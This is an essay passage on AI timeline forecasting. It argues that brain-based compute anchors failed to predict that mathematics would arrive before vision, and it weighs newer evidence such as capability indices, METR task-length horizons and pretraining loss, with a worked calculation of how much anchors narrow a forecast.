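AI systems have become much better at some things than others. In 2026 they solved several famous open problems in mathematics, some of them decades old. That November, Kelly and colleagues (2026) published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. Visual perception caused 73 per cent of the models' errors.

The weakness is narrower than that percentage suggests, since the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it concentrates on known weak points. Still, it is surprising that a system can prove a theorem nobody else could prove and then misread a simple picture, and a good forecasting method might have warned of this.

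Forecasters could not have predicted the order in which abilities arrive from any of Cotra's six anchors. Each anchor gives one compute total for a system that can do everything the forecaster cares about, with no separate figure for any ability. Even a perfect estimate of the human brain's FLOP/s would not reveal that order.

Region-based estimates come closer because they assign compute to particular jobs, but they predict the wrong order of progress. Carlsmith started from vision because engineers seemed to have nearly solved it. His middle case put fully human-level image recognition at 10¹² FLOP/s, a thousandth of his best guess for the whole brain. Someone using that figure in 2020 would have expected machines to master interpreting pictures long before research mathematics.

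Disagreement about cortical circuits doesn't help predict which abilities AI will learn first. If every cortical area learns in the same way, one method should be able to learn both vision and mathematics, but it could learn them in either order. If the areas are specialised, a general method might struggle with abilities that depend on inborn structure. Marcus and colleagues expected those abilities to be reasoning and language, because deep learning was doing well on images and speech in 2014.

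The best advance warning came from thinking about evolution, without any neural measurements. Moravec observed in the 1980s that it was easier to make computers play checkers or do intelligence tests than to give them the perception of a one-year-old. Animals have been evolving vision for hundreds of millions of years, while people have done formal mathematics for a few thousand. Yudkowsky likewise expected biology to be least efficient at complicated tasks it had started doing recently, which makes those the tasks where machines can most easily outperform it.

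Another, simpler explanation has nothing to do with brains. A computer can check a proof automatically, so developers can let a model try millions of proofs and reward the ones that work. Checking whether a model has understood a photograph usually takes a person or a carefully labelled example. This explanation can be tested, because it predicts that vision should improve quickly if developers find an easy way to check it.

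### What forecasters use now

Forecasters in 2026 have direct evidence that Cotra lacked, such as the capabilities index. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024, and a rise of 14 points a year from there gives about 167 in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* as above the earlier trend. No score on the index naturally corresponds to transformative AI, so the index measures the pace of progress much better than the remaining distance.

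Task length comes closer to measuring how far AI is from seriously accelerating its own development. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guessed that AI would need to handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months before it could provide that acceleration. If the length doubles every five months, a model at 16 hours would reach three working weeks in about 15 months and three working months in about 25. This calculation uses no brain-based figures. Its weak points are the threshold, which is a guess, and METR's tasks, which are tidier than most real work.

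Alexander credits Cotra's report with popularising the idea of a time horizon. He takes METR's results as ruling out her short-horizon anchor, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds but are not yet transformative. However, Cotra's horizon is the length of each attempt during training, while METR's is how long a task a finished model can do. A model might learn to do a 16-hour task from attempts that each last a few minutes, so METR's results don't show how long the attempts have to be.

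Developers have also begun to publish pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says Anthropic can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The measure doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, so it misses part of what makes current models capable. Kaplan released Anthropic's figures after OpenAI published its own, giving outside forecasters a trend they could previously only guess at.

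Brain-derived numbers remain mainly in models that descend from Cotra's, such as Davidson's 2023 model, which Crox's 2025 recalculation keeps in use. Davidson's model uses the brain to estimate the effective compute at which AI can do all the work, and takes everything else from measured trends. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) moves further from neuroscience and considers whether AI that improves its own software would set off runaway progress even without more chips.

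Some algorithmic improvements help only at large scale, which makes runaway progress less likely. In Davidson's invented example, mixture of experts, in which each input uses only part of a network, saves 10 per cent in a small run but makes a large one four times as efficient. He concludes that the effect is probably small, because companies seem to remeasure their progress every few months, and he asks them to publish the data. In 2021, Yudkowsky cited the same method as an advance that could upset Cotra's figures.

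### How much an anchor narrows a forecast

A forecaster who already has this direct evidence should value an anchor by how much it narrows the forecast. Suppose that the direct evidence gives a date with a standard deviation of D years and the anchor gives one with a standard deviation of A years, and that their errors have a correlation of r. The best weighted average of the two has a standard deviation S, where

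S² = D² × A² × (1 − r²) / (D² + A² − 2 × r × D × A).

If the range from the late 2020s to the mid-2040s covers two standard deviations either side of the middle, D is about 4 years. Cotra's weights and medians give a standard deviation of about 4 orders of magnitude if the last 10 per cent of the weight is placed at 10⁴³ FLOP. At growth of 10.7-fold a year, A is also about 4 years. If the errors were independent, S would be 2.8 years, and the anchors would narrow the forecast by almost a third.

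The two forecasts aren't independent, because both extrapolate the same growth in compute and algorithms, and Cotra lowered her weight on small requirements because no company had yet built a transformative system. With a correlation of 0.5, S is 3.5 years. If Yudkowsky is even partly right, the anchors are also less reliable than their stated spread implies. Doubling A to 8 years at the same correlation raises S to 4 years, so the anchors add nothing. These inputs are illustrative, but they show that an anchor can easily become uninformative to someone with good direct evidence.

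Whole-brain totals still carry the most information, mainly about late dates. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, the largest training run would pass the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP in about 2037. At Cotra's slower rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, it would do so in about 2055. Someone who accepts evolution as a soft upper limit but gives a large probability to dates after that crossing has a reason to move some of that probability earlier, while someone whose forecast already ends in the 2030s learns almost nothing. Karnofsky argued similarly in his reply to Yudkowsky that the anchors give people with short timelines based on other evidence no reason to change their minds.

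Region-based estimates offer less. They were mainly useful for checking that whole-brain totals weren't far too low, and that check had 4.5 orders of magnitude of uncertainty. They also encouraged the wrong expectation about vision, and forecasters can now test how well machines see.

Circuit-based arguments add almost nothing to a forecast of dates. Suppose neuroscientists settled the dispute over cell counts, removing a possible threefold error in the brain's running compute. In the neural-network anchors, that error has a standard deviation of 0.43 orders of magnitude in training compute. Removing it would reduce the spread of Cotra's distribution from about 4.16 orders of magnitude to 4.14. Even if the errors were independent, the combined forecast would narrow by about three days.

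The argument that the cortex computes uniformly once mattered more because it gave forecasters a reason to believe that one general learning method could produce many different abilities. In 2020 that was a serious open question. Developers have since answered much of it by building systems that write, prove theorems and read images, so forecasters no longer need the cortex as evidence that such a method exists.
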